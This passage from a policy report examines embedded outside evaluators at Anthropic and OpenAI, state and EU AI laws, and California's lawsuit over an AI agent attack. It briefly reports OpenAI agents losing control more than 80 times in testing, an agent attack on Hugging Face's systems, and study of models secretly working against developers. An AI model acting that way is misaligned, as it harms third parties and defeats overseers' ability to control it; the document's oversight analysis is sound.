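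Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The comparison describes METR's access better than its authority. A bank cannot remove its inspectors, and the regulator can order changes. METR works at Anthropic by agreement, and its only real sanction is to publish what it finds.

METR published reviews of the misalignment and automated AI research sections of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report within a month. It had already reviewed Anthropic reports in March and May, so the new reviews do not by themselves show what the extra access added. Outside assessments can still affect public debate. One recent report on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up model development raised fears that AI would soon build its own successors, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety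 program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

### OpenAI's narrower version

Altman promised in September 2026 that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. The company had already run a pilot from 21 July to 11 August with one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research. The evaluators could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI escorted them on site and did not let them take its devices out of the building. They gave the company a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They could not independently disclose what OpenAI removed from it. The review led OpenAI to fix weaknesses in its monitoring, although the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

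On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Writing as thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz sets out the terms:

| Organisation | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| **Apollo Research** | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| **METR** | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run at first; the two sides have yet to agree on the scope of a second assessment |
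| **Transluce** | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| **Goodfire** | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These projects are useful, but none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. To learn whether a commitment had survived a reorganisation, an evaluator would need to see who now does the work, which tests they skipped and who approved the exceptions. Transluce may get closer to this kind of check in early 2027, when it and OpenAI intend to run a longer assessment that includes how test results affect release decisions.

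Critics focused on access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Korbak called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that in many cases OpenAI could approve each member of the evaluators' teams. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the magazine's criticism.

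OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. It also gave up some control over publication. Apollo says the company can ask it to remove confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable. OpenAI has a legitimate reason to be careful, since evaluators who work with several laboratories could carry secrets between them, but Anthropic faces the same risk and gave METR broader access a month earlier.

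Champions inside OpenAI had been pressing for outside evaluators to get more access. During the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, Korbak warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access, while Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety, wanted to protect OpenAI's intellectual property, according to Hindustan Times. The investigators got six days on site in total. Mikita Balesni says that in his last week at OpenAI he asked colleagues why evaluators were still negotiating over small improvements when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. OpenAI had dismissed both men by the time it announced its terms. Losing them may partly explain the narrower terms, but the negotiations were already going badly while they were there.

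### Legal duties that stay when people leave

A law can bind a company no matter who runs it. Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* describes California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, as the first American law to regulate developers of frontier models. The largest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. If they break it, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

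SB 53 makes a previously voluntary safety framework a legal requirement, but lets the company decide most of its contents. A developer can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Someone who replaces a champion therefore can't ignore the framework but can rewrite it. Because the change must be published, remaining staff and outsiders have a chance to object.

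| | Status in early December 2026 | Who can act | What they learn | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California's SB 53** | In force since January 2026 | State attorney general | Published frameworks, incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Up to $1 million per violation |
| **New York's RAISE Act** | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | State attorney general | Published frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
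| **EU rules for general-purpose models** | Duties since August 2025; power to fine since August 2026 | European Commission | Company documents, incident reports and its own evaluations | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **White House accord** | Signed in September 2026; voluntary | No one with legal power to enforce it | Results of independent assessments | Bad publicity |

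The European rules have the largest fines and let officials test a model themselves, so they depend less on what the company chooses to disclose. But the EU's code of practice, which helps developers comply, calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining the term, as Charnock and colleagues point out. OpenAI and Anthropic could both claim to meet that standard, although they offer very different access.

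The accord has no legal force, but it has had some effect. OpenAI said its November agreements supported its promise under the accord to accept independent assessments, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger pledge of employee-like access. The vague promise to the government may have given the company an easier standard to meet than its chief executive's specific public pledge.

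### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on the day the company announced its evaluators. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and created a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and court orders. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state wants a judge to make the company change how it works.

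These claims rest on general business and nuisance law, and the penalties are far smaller than those in SB 53. One reason for relying on general law may be that SB 53 defines reportable incidents narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured, although some cases of a model deceiving its developer also count. An attack that damages another company's systems could fall outside the definition.

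The case suggests that the state can act against a company without a champion inside it. Hugging Face had noticed the attack and made it public, 15 states had demanded information, and California had served a subpoena. According to the complaint, OpenAI itself reported losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on any of this, and OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

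But the lawsuit came four months after the attack. A safety employee who objected to the test beforehand could have prevented the harm, whereas the attorney general can mainly punish it and try to prevent a repeat. The threat of a lawsuit may help such an employee win the argument next time, much as ethics staff found that citing the law was the best way to change a product.

### Rules that need someone to invoke them

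Some rules work without much help from insiders. Anyone can see whether a company has published its framework, and OpenAI rated Astra under a threshold whose original champions were no longer involved in applying it. But some failures are nearly invisible from outside. Members of the Superalignment team had to tell a journalist that they were not getting their compute, and most people learned of the unreviewed release in India only after Rosie Campbell testified. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* reports that Shaunna Thomas, who runs a political group that campaigns on AI, argued after OpenAI's dismissals that insiders are crucial "in the absence of clear regulations". Even with clear regulations, regulators would need insiders to tell them when someone has broken a rule.

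SB 53 tries to protect these insiders. A developer may not punish safety staff for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also let staff report concerns anonymously and normally pass those reports to officers and directors every quarter. With such a system in 2023, OpenAI's independent directors might have heard from several employees and relied less on Sutskever and Murati.

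SB 53's whistleblower protection has two large gaps. It covers only employees whose jobs include assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, so Jacob Coxon, who trained models at Anthropic, would probably not have qualified. California's general whistleblower law covers more employees, but it mainly protects reports of illegal conduct. SB 53 also does not list journalists or outside evaluators among the people to whom staff can safely report. An employee who tells METR about a dangerous test may therefore have less protection than one who tells the attorney general, even if METR understands the problem much better.

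It is still unwise to rely on a single trusted insider. Sutskever said in his deposition that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will probably be good at gaining power, and that choosing among such people will be like choosing between politicians. He thought it would be very hard for anyone like a saint to get there. The same caution applies to champions, who can be mistaken, change their minds or lose their jobs. Formal arrangements should make it easier for many people to raise a concern, so that a commitment does not depend on one person.

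Anthropic's agreement with METR encourages all Anthropic employees to talk to the evaluators. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo is more restrictive. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the evaluators must involve the company before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so in its report. An employee who wanted to warn the evaluators without the company finding out would need another way to do it.
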